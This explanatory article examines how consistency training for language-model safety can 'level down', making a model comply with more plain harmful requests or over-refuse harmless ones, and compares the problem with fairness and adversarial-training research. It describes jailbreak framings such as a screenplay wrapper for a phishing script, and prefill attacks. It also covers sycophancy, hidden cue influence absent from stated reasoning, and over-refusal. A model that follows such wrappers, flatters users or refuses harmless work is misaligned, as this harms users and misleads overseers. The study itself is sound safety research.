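# How training AI models to behave consistently can make them less safe by leveling down

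## What is consistency training, and what is leveling down?

Consistency training is a set of methods for fine-tuning a language model to behave the same way on inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a user's opinion about the answer or a fictional frame around a dangerous request. It grew out of consistency regularization, an older technique that trains a model to make the same prediction for an example and an altered copy of it. Researchers have applied consistency training to the safety of chat models since 2024. Leveling down is one way the method can fail, in which the model becomes consistent by giving up good behavior it already had.

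*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a request for a phishing script, a text that tricks people into handing over personal information. A model that refuses the plain request may write the script when the user presents it as a scene in a screenplay for a film festival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95 of 100 plain requests and 40 of 100 film scenes. Training could close this 55-point gap by leveling up, which means teaching the model to refuse 95 of the film scenes too. It could also close the gap by leveling down, which means teaching the model to comply with more of the plain requests, until it refuses only 40 of them. Both would bring the gap to zero. So would a model that ends up refusing 70 of each, having improved on the film scenes and worsened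 on the plain requests.

### Cues, wrappers and the faults they cause

The film scene is a jailbreak, a prompt that puts a harmful request inside some framing, such as role-play or a hypothetical, to get past a model's training to refuse. Sycophancy is a related, milder fault in which a model agrees with the user's view even when the view is wrong. If the user says "I think the answer is C", a sycophantic model becomes more likely to answer C. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms for both faults. The clean prompt is the request by itself, and the wrapped prompt is the same request with the jailbreak text or the user's opinion added.

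The added text is called a cue. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which uses multiple-choice questions, defines a cue as text that points to one answer option without giving valid evidence for it. Examples include a user's guess and an earlier answer left in the conversation. A cue may happen to point to the right answer, so calling it "irrelevant" means only that it isn't evidence, not that following it always leads to error.

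A model can also err by over-refusing, which means refusing harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Over-refusal matters for consistency training because a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. Irpan and colleagues test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous, drawn from two collections, XSTest and WildJailbreak, with 86 prompts from one and 105 from the other. They check only whether the model refused, so a useless answer does not count as a refusal.

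### The general objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the goal that these methods share as a single quantity to minimize:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\,d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\, f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big)\right]$$

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions of it (or two ways of sampling an answer to it). The function f, which depends on the model's parameters θ, gives the answer, its probability, or some internal state, depending on what is being compared. The distance d is zero when the two results match and grows as they diverge. 𝔼 is the average over many requests and versions, and training adjusts θ to make that average small.

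To see the formula at work, let f record only whether the model refuses, and let d be 0 if it does the same thing on both versions and 1 if it does not. The loss is then the share of pairs on which the model refuses one version and answers the other. In the phishing example, if every request that the model refuses as a film scene is also one it refuses plainly, the loss is 0.55. It drops to zero if the model refuses every request on both sides, and equally if it answers every one. (Practical methods use smoother quantities, such as the probabilities of words, because a yes-or-no count gives the training algorithm no slope to follow.)

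Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should optimize language models for self-consistency, and they express the same idea as a score to maximize. Their function φ takes two inputs and two outputs and returns 0 if the outputs stand in the right relation and −1 if they do not. Training maximizes its average. The right relation depends on the case. If a model calls a statement true, for example, it should call a contradictory statement false. For sycophancy and jailbreaks, the two outputs should be the same. Pres and colleagues call this invariance and write it as f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is a change that should not affect the output, such as adding the user's opinion.

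Neither formula contains a term for the quality of the outputs. Africa and Mani write that "consistency is not the same as correctness", since a model can be consistently helpful or consistently deceptive. Pres and colleagues, who favor the approach, warn of "degenerate fixed points", outcomes that satisfy the consistency measure but are useless, such as a model so cautious that it trivially avoids contradiction. They recommend combining consistency training with an ordinary objective that rewards good answers one at a time, using a weight λ to balance the two.

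### Bias-augmented consistency training, step by step

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, the best-known method for language models. The developer first has the model answer a set of clean prompts and saves the answers as targets. The developer then adds a cue to each prompt and fine-tunes the model to produce the saved answer when given the prompt with the cue. The fine-tuning is ordinary supervised learning, which raises the probability of the target one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

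Irpan, Turner and colleagues give a toy example in the post presenting their work. The clean prompt is "What is 2+2?" and the model answers "4". The wrapped prompt adds a claim that a math expert usually answers 5, then asks the same question. The training target for the wrapped prompt is still "4". The clean prompt is the reference side of the pair, which means the model's behavior on the wrapped prompt has to match its behavior on the clean one. BCT compares the model's outputs, while a related method, activation consistency training (ACT), compares its internal activations.

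Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, mostly to stop it from reasoning its way to whatever answer the user had suggested. Several details of their recipe matter for what the model can learn:

- The cue named a randomly chosen option, so it was sometimes right. They wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue. A cue that was always wrong could have taught the model to go against it.
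- They wrote the cue in 64 slightly different wordings, added a negated form, and varied its place in the prompt.
- Half of the 10,000 training pairs had step-by-step reasoning as the target and half had only an answer. Another 10,000 examples of general instruction-following, also answered by the model itself, went in to preserve its ordinary abilities.
- A control model got the same amount of fine-tuning on clean prompts with clean answers, which separates the effect of consistency from the effect of further training on the model's own words.

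For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues added a filter. They took harmful instructions from HarmBench, a standard test set, and wrapped them in role-play, adversarial prefixes and suffixes, or long lists of harmless requests. They ran the model on both versions and kept only the pairs where it refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. The filter ensured that the reference side was the better-behaved one in every remaining pair.

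### Why developers like it

Consistency training needs few human judgments about the right answer, which are usually what safety training needs most. BCT uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt in place of an answer key. This helps most where a human grader would struggle. Chua and colleagues found that in 27.2% of all its responses on one test set, GPT-3.5 gave reasoning that was logically valid and supported its final answer, but was still biased by the cue. A grader reading one such response alone would see little wrong with it.

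The alternative is to train on a fixed dataset of approved responses, which Irpan and colleagues say can become outdated in two ways. Specification staleness occurs when the developer changes the rules. If the company decides that refusals should be more straightforward, for example, the old examples still teach the old tone. Capability staleness occurs when an older, weaker model wrote the target responses, which can reduce a newer model's capabilities. BCT generates new targets from the model being trained, so a change in its behavior on clean prompts carries over to wrapped ones without anyone rewriting the data. The benefit for specifications follows from this design, but the benefit for capabilities has to be tested, and Irpan and colleagues found mixed evidence for it.

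Consistency training also appeals because it treats several problems as one. Pres and colleagues point out that a sycophantic reply can look coherent by itself, and that the fault shows only in comparison with the reply to a user who holds a different opinion. Han and colleagues likewise classify both sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds methods that match more parts of the network's internals and applies consistency training to new threats, including prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply.

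"Largely label-free" training still depends on human judgment, because somebody has to choose the clean prompts, write the wrappers and design the filter. It also assumes, as Han and colleagues state openly, that the model behaves correctly on one specified member of each pair. In their post, Irpan and colleagues suggest that alignment may sometimes be a matter of "saying the same thing across situations" rather than of saying exactly the right thing. That idea is attractive as long as the repeated answer is a good one. Training on the model's clean-prompt answers passes on their mistakes as well as their good judgment, because it has no independent way to tell them apart.

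### Where the term comes from

The phrase "leveling down" comes from moral philosophy. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) examined the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. On this view, removing inequality is an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. If the better off suffer a misfortune that leaves them as badly off as everyone else, the inequality disappears. The view therefore implies that the misfortune was in one way welcome, even though it was "worse for some people, and better for no one". Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection.

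The lecture's examples show that the objection covers only policies that make the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone. One policy would take an eye from each sighted person and give it to someone blind. Parfit was inclined to defend a purified version of this policy, in which every birth produces twins and one of them is always blind, because the blind twin gains a great deal. Putting out the eyes of the sighted merely so that everyone is blind also harms the better-off, but it benefits nobody.

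Parfit also distinguished pure egalitarians, who care only about equality, from pluralists, who also care about how well off people are. Given a choice between a world with everyone at 150 units of well-being and one with half at 199 and half at 200, a pure egalitarian must choose the first, even though everyone is worse off in it. A pluralist can choose the second. Pluralists could therefore reply to the objection that they never think leveling down is better overall, but Parfit answered that they still think there is something good about it. Parfit (2012) rejected this reply again, on the ground that a moral theory can be wrong about what counts in favor of an outcome even when its overall conclusions are sensible.

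A loss that measures only disagreement ranks outcomes as a pure egalitarian does. Adding a separate reward for good answers, as Pres and colleagues recommend, makes the objective pluralist. The analogy is imperfect in a way that strengthens the leveling-down objection. Some philosophers value equality between people in itself, but it is hard to see who would value equality between prompts in itself. Refusing to write a phishing script for half the people who ask is better than refusing none of them, and the inconsistency is no reason to regret the refusals. Consistency has instrumental value because it makes a model easier to predict and harder to manipulate.

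### Leveling down in fair machine learning

Zietlow and colleagues described leveling down in computer vision in 2022. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, then examined it across machine learning more broadly and tied it to the philosophical debate. They criticized the common practice of defining a fair system as one that performs equally well for different groups, then adjusting the system until it does. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white ones. Recall is the share of future cancer cases that the system predicts, so low recall means missed cancers.

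In this example, groups A and B each have 100 patients who will develop cancer. The figures are invented, but the steps follow Mittelstadt and colleagues.

| Stage | Recall, group A | Recall, group B | Gap | Cancers missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 50 |
| More borderline patients flagged in B | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 35 |
| Then leveled down | 75% | 75% | 0 | 50 |
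| Or leveled up | 90% | 90% | 0 | 20 |

Flagging more borderline patients in group B helps that group but causes some false alarms. The developer may then decide that any more false alarms would be unacceptable. A gap of 15 points remains, which the developer can easily remove by relabeling some of group A's borderline patients as low risk. Fifteen more people in group A then go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B is better off. The system now misses as many cancers as it did at the start, but it scores perfectly on the usual measure of fairness.

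Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute this to underspecified equality constraints. A rule that two groups must have equal recall allows 90% for both or 10% for both. In practice, developers choose the most accurate system among those that are equal enough. Changing predictions the system was unsure about loses the least accuracy, and both groups contain such predictions. Raising group B all the way to 90% would mean overriding more confident predictions, which would lose more accuracy. So the optimizer moves both groups toward a middle value. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that the disadvantaged group improved while the advantaged one did worse.

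They also blame developers for often publishing the difference between two groups' rates instead of the rates themselves, because a difference alone doesn't show who gained and who lost. Both bottom rows of the table, for example, show a gap of zero. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as recall of at least 85%, so that a system can meet the requirement only by performing well enough for each group.

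### Four outcomes to keep apart

In language models, leveling down in the strict sense means that a model responded better to one of two paired prompts, and training made the two responses more alike but made the better one worse. For example, a model that used to refuse a plain request for a phishing script writes the script after training. Which response counts as better depends on the request. If a model answers a harmless question asked plainly but refuses it inside a story, then learning to refuse both is also leveling down, and the result is over-refusal.

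Entrenchment is the spreading or strengthening of bad behavior that the reference side already showed. Suppose a model praises a hopeless business plan whether or not the user claims to have written it. The responses are already nearly consistent and neither side has good behavior to lose, but training on the model's own praise can still strengthen the habit. Africa and Mani argue that this is to be expected when a fault is stable across the versions being compared. In models they had deliberately made sycophantic, consistency training made the sycophancy worse more often than not. Entrenchment is also leveling down only when the reference side is the worse one and the other side learns to match it. The better-behaved side then gets worse to close the gap, and the source of the decline is known.

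Training can also worsen a model's behavior on prompts outside the training pairs. A model might learn to refuse phishing scripts however the user frames them, which is leveling up on every pair in the data, but then also refuse a novelist who wants a harmless scene about a con artist. Irpan and colleagues note a similar risk, that a model taught to ignore irrelevant text may come to ignore too much. The harm to the novelist is a side effect rather than leveling down, because the prompts that got worse are not the ones that training made consistent. It would not appear even in a record of both sides of every training pair.

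Finally, hidden influence involves no visible decline. The model's answers with and without the cue become more similar, but the cue still affects how the model reaches them, and the effect may reappear in situations nobody has tested. For instance, Gupta and colleagues found that the parts of the network through which cues influenced answers before consistency training still accounted for most of the cue-induced errors that remained afterward. Reading the model's stated reasoning is a poor way to detect this influence. Chua and colleagues examined 1,040 responses that had followed a cue and, for most kinds of cue, found none that mentioned it.

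## Why does a loss that rewards agreement not care which side moves?

A consistency loss falls by the same amount whether the better behavior gets worse or the worse behavior gets better. Which behavior training changes depends on features of the model that are unrelated to how good either behavior is. We can identify those features with a small calculation using invented numbers.

### Two refusal rates

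Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time when the user asks plainly, and 30% of the time when the user wraps the request in a story. Call the clean refusal rate p and the wrapped rate q, and let the loss be half the squared gap between them:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)^2$$

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, takes many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The slope of this loss is 0.65 with respect to p and −0.65 with respect to q. If training could adjust the two rates directly, every step would lower p and raise q by the same amount until they met halfway, at 0.625. The model would then comply with 37.5% of plain requests, up from 5%.

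But a network produces a refusal rate indirectly, by computing a score called a logit, which can be any number. An S-shaped curve turns the logit a into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). A logit of 0 gives 50%, 2.94 gives 95%, and −0.85 gives 30%. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at a rate of 30% but only 0.0475 at 95%.

That slope shrinks both the update to the logit and the logit's effect on the rate, so at the start of training the wrapped rate moves about 20 times as fast as the clean one. If each prompt has its own logit, the two rates meet at about 0.87. (With very small steps, a + sinh a + b + sinh b stays constant, where b is the wrapped logit, and this fixes the meeting point.) The result is mostly leveling up, although compliance with plain requests still rises from 5% to 13%.

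If the clean rate starts at 0.70 and the wrapped rate at 0.05, the gap is again 65 points and the clean side is again better, but the rates now meet at about 0.13. The clean side loses 57 points and the wrapped side gains 8.

The side whose probability is nearer to 0 or 1 barely moves, and the other side moves toward it. The direction therefore depends on the model's confidence, not on which behavior is better. This may improve safety when the model refuses firmly, but it reduces safety when a jailbreak works almost every time, because the model then complies more confidently than it refuses.

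Measuring the gap differently changes where the two sides meet, but the pattern stays the same. The table includes the symmetric KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over both directions.

| What training adjusts, and the gap it minimizes | Start: 0.95 clean, 0.30 wrapped | Start: 0.70 clean, 0.05 wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Rates, squared gap between rates | 0.625 | 0.375 |
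| Logits, squared gap between logits | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Logits, symmetric KL divergence | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logits, squared gap between rates | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The two figures in each row must add up to 1 because swapping the labels "refuse" and "comply" turns one starting point into the other and leaves every one of these losses unchanged. For the same reason, none of these losses can favor the better of the two responses.

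### All the ways to agree

Giving each prompt its own logit is unrealistic, since the same weights produce both answers. A slightly better toy model has two shared quantities. The first, a, is the model's general tendency to refuse, so the clean prompt has logit a. The second, w, is the amount by which the wrapper weakens that tendency, so the wrapped prompt has logit a − w. A harmless request that superficially resembles the harmful one has logit a − 5. The training data doesn't include the harmless request, but its logit changes whenever a does.

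| Model | a | w | Refuses plain | Refuses wrapped | Gap | Refuses harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.94 | 3.79 | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 11% |
| Ignores the wrapper | 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 0 | 11% |
| Refuses everything | 9 | 3.79 | 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 98% |
| Complies with everything | −5 | 3.79 | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0.7 points | under 0.01% |

All three trained models nearly eliminate the gap, but only one has learned what the developer wanted. In the other two, w is still 3.79, so the wrapper lowers the refusal logit as much as it did before training. The rates are close only because both logits now lie on the flat part of the curve, where even a large difference in logits barely changes the rate. The wrapper would again affect the rate on a new request with a logit nearer the middle.

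Starting from the first row, with the same step size for w and a, gradient descent lowers w but also raises a, the general tendency to refuse, because raising a increases the wrapped rate much more than the clean rate. By the time the gap falls below two percentage points, the model refuses about 99% of plain requests, 97% of wrapped ones and half of harmless requests.

From the other starting point, where the model refuses 70% of plain requests and 5% of wrapped ones, the same procedure lowers a. When the gap falls below two points, the model refuses only about 2% of plain requests and fewer than 0.1% of wrapped ones. Even the wrapped rate, which had the most room to improve, has fallen. That couldn't happen when each prompt had its own logit. These results depend on how easily training can change each quantity. If w responded much faster than a, training would end up close to the model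 that ignores the wrapper.

If a model can only refuse or comply, the loss is zero whenever the wrapper around a request doesn't change the model's decision. With ten requests, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) such patterns of decisions. They include refusing exactly the requests the model should refuse, refusing exactly the ones it shouldn't, refusing all ten, and complying with all ten. The loss is the same for all of them, so the starting point, the optimizer and the structure of the network determine which one the model learns.

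This has happened in practice. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. On 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, rewording the question flipped the answer 14.6% of the time. They first fine-tuned the model only to minimize the symmetric KL divergence between its answers to the two wordings. Within one pass through the data, it was answering "Yes" to every question, and its accuracy had dropped to chance.

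Sadanandan and Behzadan also tracked MedGemma's margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and found that it hardly differed between wordings. In the toy model that refuses everything, the logits still differ by 3.79. MedGemma's failure therefore went beyond the flat part of the curve, because the model had stopped responding to both the wording and the X-ray. Researchers who train image networks without labels call this kind of failure collapse.

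### Adding a reward for good answers

Sadanandan and Behzadan prevented the collapse by adding a second term to the loss, which rewarded the correct answer under both wordings. The flip rate then fell to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change small enough to be chance. On 250 questions from a Spanish collection of X-rays that the model had not trained on, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose by three points. In preliminary runs, putting too little weight on accuracy risked partial collapse, and putting too much reduced the gain in consistency. The fix also requires an answer key, and much of the appeal of consistency training is that it doesn't need one.

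Besides the weighted sum, Pres and colleagues describe two other ways to combine consistency with an ordinary objective. One is a hard constraint, under which the developer considers only consistent models and picks the one with the best ordinary score. Applied to the ten requests above, this would select the right pattern out of the 1,024 if that pattern had the best ordinary score among the consistent ones. The other is to find the consistent distribution of outputs closest to the model's current one and train toward it. This limits how far the model drifts, but the better side may still behave worse in that distribution than it did before.

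With a weighted sum, it is possible to work out when the better side starts to lose. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, train a language model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of the person concerned, and where that difference shouldn't affect the answer. A separate reward model scores each response for quality. If μ and μ′ are the average scores on the two sides of a pair, the consistency loss is ½(μ − μ′)², the squared gap again. Its gradient is

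$$(\mu - \mu')\,\nabla\mu \;-\; (\mu - \mu')\,\nabla\mu'$$

where ∇μ is the change to the weights that would raise μ fastest. Descending this gradient lowers the higher-scoring side and raises the lower-scoring one, as Demir and colleagues note. By itself, then, the loss levels down and up at once.

They don't use it by itself, however. Each response also earns its ordinary quality reward, standardized within a group of responses to the same prompt, and a weight α controls the strength of the consistency correction. Leaving aside a small adjustment for sampling, the training reward for a response with score r on the better side is

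$$(r - \bar r)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \alpha\,(\mu - \mu')\right)$$

where r̄ is the group's average score and s its standard deviation. As long as the second bracket is positive, better responses still earn more, so the better side keeps improving, only more slowly. On the worse side the minus sign becomes a plus, and improvement speeds up. The reward turns against good responses on the better side only when α times the gap times s exceeds 1. With α at 0.1, the value Demir and colleagues chose, and an invented s of 2, the gap would have to be larger than 5.

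So a quality reward can turn a loss that levels down into one that mostly levels up, if the consistency term is not too strong. Demir and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for α, using a refined version of the loss and a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The largest value did most to close the gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people. But it lowered the scores that the reward model gave, accuracy on a second fairness benchmark, and other language models' ratings of open-ended answers. None of these measures separates the two sides of a pair, so the decline could be leveling down or a general loss of quality.

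The refined loss deals with another way to lose quality. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model scored an identical response about 0.24 higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a black one, and about as much higher for a man than for a woman. The simple loss would treat that difference as a real gap and push down the quality of answers on the side with the inflated scores, even though those answers were no better to begin with. The refined loss swaps the demographic words in each response so that responses from both sides can be scored under the same prompt.

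### Stop-gradient and the two halves of the loss

A developer who knows which side is better can also change the loss using stop-gradient, which treats one quantity as a constant when computing an update. The program still uses the quantity's current value, but no update passes through it. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) used stop-gradient to split a symmetric loss into its parts in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*.

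They worked on adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to withstand an attacker who alters pictures too slightly for a person to notice. Let z be the network's internal representation of a clean picture and z′ its representation of the altered one. The simplest approach trains the network to classify both pictures correctly and adds a penalty for the distance between z and z′. Waseda and colleagues split that penalty into two halves, writing sg for stop-gradient:

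$$\mathrm{Dist}(z', z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{Dist}\big(z', \mathrm{sg}(z)\big) + \mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z'), z\big)\Big]$$

The two distances in the bracket are always equal and differ only in which representation they update. Minimizing Dist(z′, sg(z)) moves the altered picture's representation toward the clean one, which Waseda and colleagues call purification. Minimizing Dist(sg(z′), z) moves the clean representation toward the altered one, which they call corruption.

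A single linear layer shows why corruption does harm. If x is the clean picture, δ the attacker's alteration and W the layer's weights, then the layer's representation is z = Wᵀx for the clean picture and z′ = Wᵀx + Wᵀδ for the altered one. Purification shrinks Wᵀδ. Corruption pulls z toward z′, which includes Wᵀδ, and the network cannot predict that term from the clean picture because it depends on what the attacker did.

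In the toy example with separate logits, a stop-gradient on the clean side keeps the clean rate where it is while the wrapped rate rises to meet it, whether the rates start at 0.95 and 0.30 or at 0.70 and 0.05. The protection is weaker when the two prompts share weights. The loss still doesn't reward lowering the clean rate, because it treats that rate as a constant, but updates that raise the wrapped rate can also change how the model responds to other requests. Suppose the target stays at 0.95 throughout. The wrapped logit has to rise by 3.79, and with equal step sizes half of that comes from lowering w and half from raising a. The model ends up refusing 95% of wrapped requests and 99% of clean ones, but it also refuses 46% of harmless ones, up from 11%.

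### Gradient conflict

Waseda and colleagues link the corruption half to gradient conflict, in which the gradients of two losses have a negative dot product, so a step that reduces one loss increases the other. Under the simple symmetric penalty, the similarity between the gradients of the classification loss and the distance penalty was near zero, and the two conflicted on more than 40% of the network's parameters. In a further check, the proportion stayed at about half across different batch sizes, so small samples did not cause the conflict.

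Those figures are weak evidence of conflict, because two unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and would disagree on about half of the parameters. Better evidence comes from minimizing each half of the penalty separately. The corruption half produced strong conflict with classification, and the purification half greatly reduced it. On one network, a stop-gradient on the clean side raised the average similarity from 0.06 to 0.68.

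*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a related conflict between the gradient for classifying clean inputs and the gradient for classifying attacked ones. It measures conflict by multiplying the lengths of the two gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which gives zero when they point the same way. In a synthetic experiment, stronger attacks increased the conflict, and accuracy fell on both clean and attacked inputs. The experiment supports the broad idea that the two kinds of input pull shared weights in different directions, but it doesn't test the corruption half in particular, because both gradients came from classification.

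Reducing the conflict did not reliably improve the classifier. Waseda and colleagues tested stop-gradient alone and with separate batch normalization, using two networks and two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (100 categories). Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
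|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric penalty | 82.93 / 46.50 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.70 / 20.72 |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47 / 45.21 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 61.82 / 19.76 |
| With separate batch normalization | 84.35 / 47.96 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 62.72 / 24.32 |
| With both | 85.51 / 49.30 | 88.27 / 47.98 | 67.04 / 22.25 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

By itself, stop-gradient improved accuracy both on clean images and under attack in two of the four settings. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 it made both slightly worse, and on CIFAR-100 with the larger network it raised clean accuracy by a tenth of a point and lowered accuracy under attack by a point. Separate batch normalization helped in every setting. Adding stop-gradient to it then raised clean accuracy by a little over one point on CIFAR-10 and by about five on CIFAR-100, while accuracy under attack changed by between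 −0.2 and +1.3 points. Most of the benefit was therefore in clean accuracy, as one would expect if the symmetric penalty had been leveling it down.

Batch normalization is a step in many image networks that rescales internal values using their average and spread over a batch of pictures. Clean and attacked pictures produce different averages, so when both pass through the same step, the shared statistics fit neither well. Waseda and colleagues gave each kind its own normalization during training and, after training, used the attacked pictures' version for all pictures.

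A test on their finished system shows how much this step matters. With the normalization for attacked images, the network correctly classified 87.93% of clean images and 52.13% of images under a somewhat weaker attack. With the normalization for clean images, and every other weight the same, it correctly classified 92.84% of the clean images and 1.98% of the attacked ones.

The mixture problem also explains why stop-gradient doesn't always help. Removing the corruption half prevents the harm it does, but also removes part of the pressure toward agreement. The two representations then drift further apart, and shared normalization statistics fit them even worse. Stop-gradient helped consistently only when combined with separate normalization, which dealt with this side effect.

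Agreement was a poor guide to which network was best. Under the symmetric penalty, the cosine similarity between representations of clean and attacked images reached 0.9985 out of a maximum of 1. This was the highest of the methods Waseda and colleagues compared, but the representations separated the categories less clearly. Their own full method had a similarity of 0.9450 and was more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

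They got similar results when they matched outputs instead of internal representations, which is closer to how most language-model methods work. They started from TRADES, an established defense that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Adding stop-gradient and separate normalization raised clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. Removing only stop-gradient lowered clean accuracy to 82.13%, and removing only separate normalization lowered it to 80.90%, slightly below the original TRADES.

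### From image classifiers to language models

The split into two halves is algebra, so it applies to any symmetric loss, including one on a language model's answers. It also applies to reinforcement learning. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reward a language model for bringing the rate of some behavior on one prompt closer to a target rate. In their example, the model picks a wrong option 40% of the time when a cue suggests it and 5% of the time without the cue. The method can be made symmetric by setting the target to the average over all the prompts, which is 22.5% here.

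Under their formula, a response to the uncued question that picks the wrong option would then earn a reward of about +0.17, and one that avoids it would earn about −0.01. Training would reward the model for making mistakes that nobody had suggested to it. Imran and colleagues used the one-sided version in all their experiments, with the rate on the uncued prompt as the target.

A stop-gradient also has to be on the correct side. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a loss that compares a model's prediction on an input with its prediction on a perturbed copy, and puts the stop-gradient on the perturbed copy. Taken literally, the formula moves the clean prediction toward the perturbed one, which is the harmful direction. The accompanying text describes the opposite aim, matching the output on the reference input, so the notation may be a mistake. The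 full objective also includes an ordinary loss on correctly labeled clean inputs, which would limit the damage. Activation consistency training, as Irpan and colleagues define it, instead puts the stop-gradient on the clean activations, which come from a copy of the model made before training. BCT doesn't need a stop-gradient because its targets are saved text, which gradients can't pass through.

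The findings about batch normalization don't transfer directly to language models. Almost all of these are Transformers, which normalize each token's internal values separately and keep no running statistics over a batch. Waseda and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Stop-gradient might work better alone in a language model, since there are no shared statistics to disrupt, or some other shared part of the network might cause similar trouble. Their experiments can't show which, because stop-gradient produced large gains only in combination with a batch normalization fix that doesn't apply to Transformers.

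Another, more worrying difference is that consistency training without labels may have no opposing gradient. The image classifiers trained on correct labels throughout, so there was always a gradient opposing the corruption half, and the opposition showed up as gradient conflict. Without labels, a developer who looked for conflict might have no second gradient to compare, and the clean side could decline unopposed. Gradient conflict can slow learning, but it also shows that part of the objective is still favoring good behavior.

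In the image experiments, an attacker chose the alteration to cause errors, so the altered picture was known to be the corrupted one. With a pair of prompts, the wrapped version may get the better response. For example, a model might wrongly refuse a plain question about killing a frozen computer process but answer it when a character in a story asks. Putting the stop-gradient on the plain prompt would then teach the model to refuse in the story too.

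## What did earlier research on self-training find about errors and collapse?

Researchers trained models on their own answers long before anyone applied the idea to the safety of chat models, and they ran into two kinds of failure. In confirmation bias, a model learns some of its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. Its outputs still vary with the input, but more of them are confidently wrong. In collapse, the model gives the same output whatever the input. MedGemma collapsed when it answered "Yes" to every question about an X-ray. With confirmation bias, it might have kept reading most X-rays correctly while becoming more confident that one harmless kind of shadow was a tumor.

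Collapse and individual labeling errors need different remedies. Penalizing a model for putting every input in the same class helps prevent collapse, but it doesn't correct a wrong label on a particular image.

### Pseudo-labels and consistency regularization

Researchers had already seen both failures in semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In pseudo-labeling, the developer trains a classifier on the labeled examples, uses it to label the rest, and then trains it on those labels as if they were correct. Many methods combine this with consistency regularization by using the prediction for one altered copy of an image as the label for another copy, much as BCT does with clean and wrapped prompts.

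Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog a 60% chance of being a cat. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the push on the "cat" logit equals the target minus the current probability. The pseudo-label "cat" sets the target to 1, so the push is +0.4. If the probability reaches 80%, the pseudo-label is still "cat" and the push is +0.2. The correct label would have set the target to 0, making the initial push −0.6. Because the model uses the same weights for every image, it also becomes more likely to label similar dogs "cat", which produces more wrong pseudo-labels for the next round.

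### Reducing confirmation bias in image classifiers

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured how much damage this does and tested ways to limit it. In their main experiments, they kept the labels of 500 or 4,000 images from CIFAR-10 and treated the other training images as unlabeled. They trained a 13-layer network on the labeled images for 10 passes, then on all the training images, replacing the pseudo-labels with the network's latest predictions after each pass. The pseudo-labels were "soft", meaning they gave a probability for each class instead of a single choice.

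The table shows the percentage of validation images that the network misclassified, including results for CIFAR-100.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
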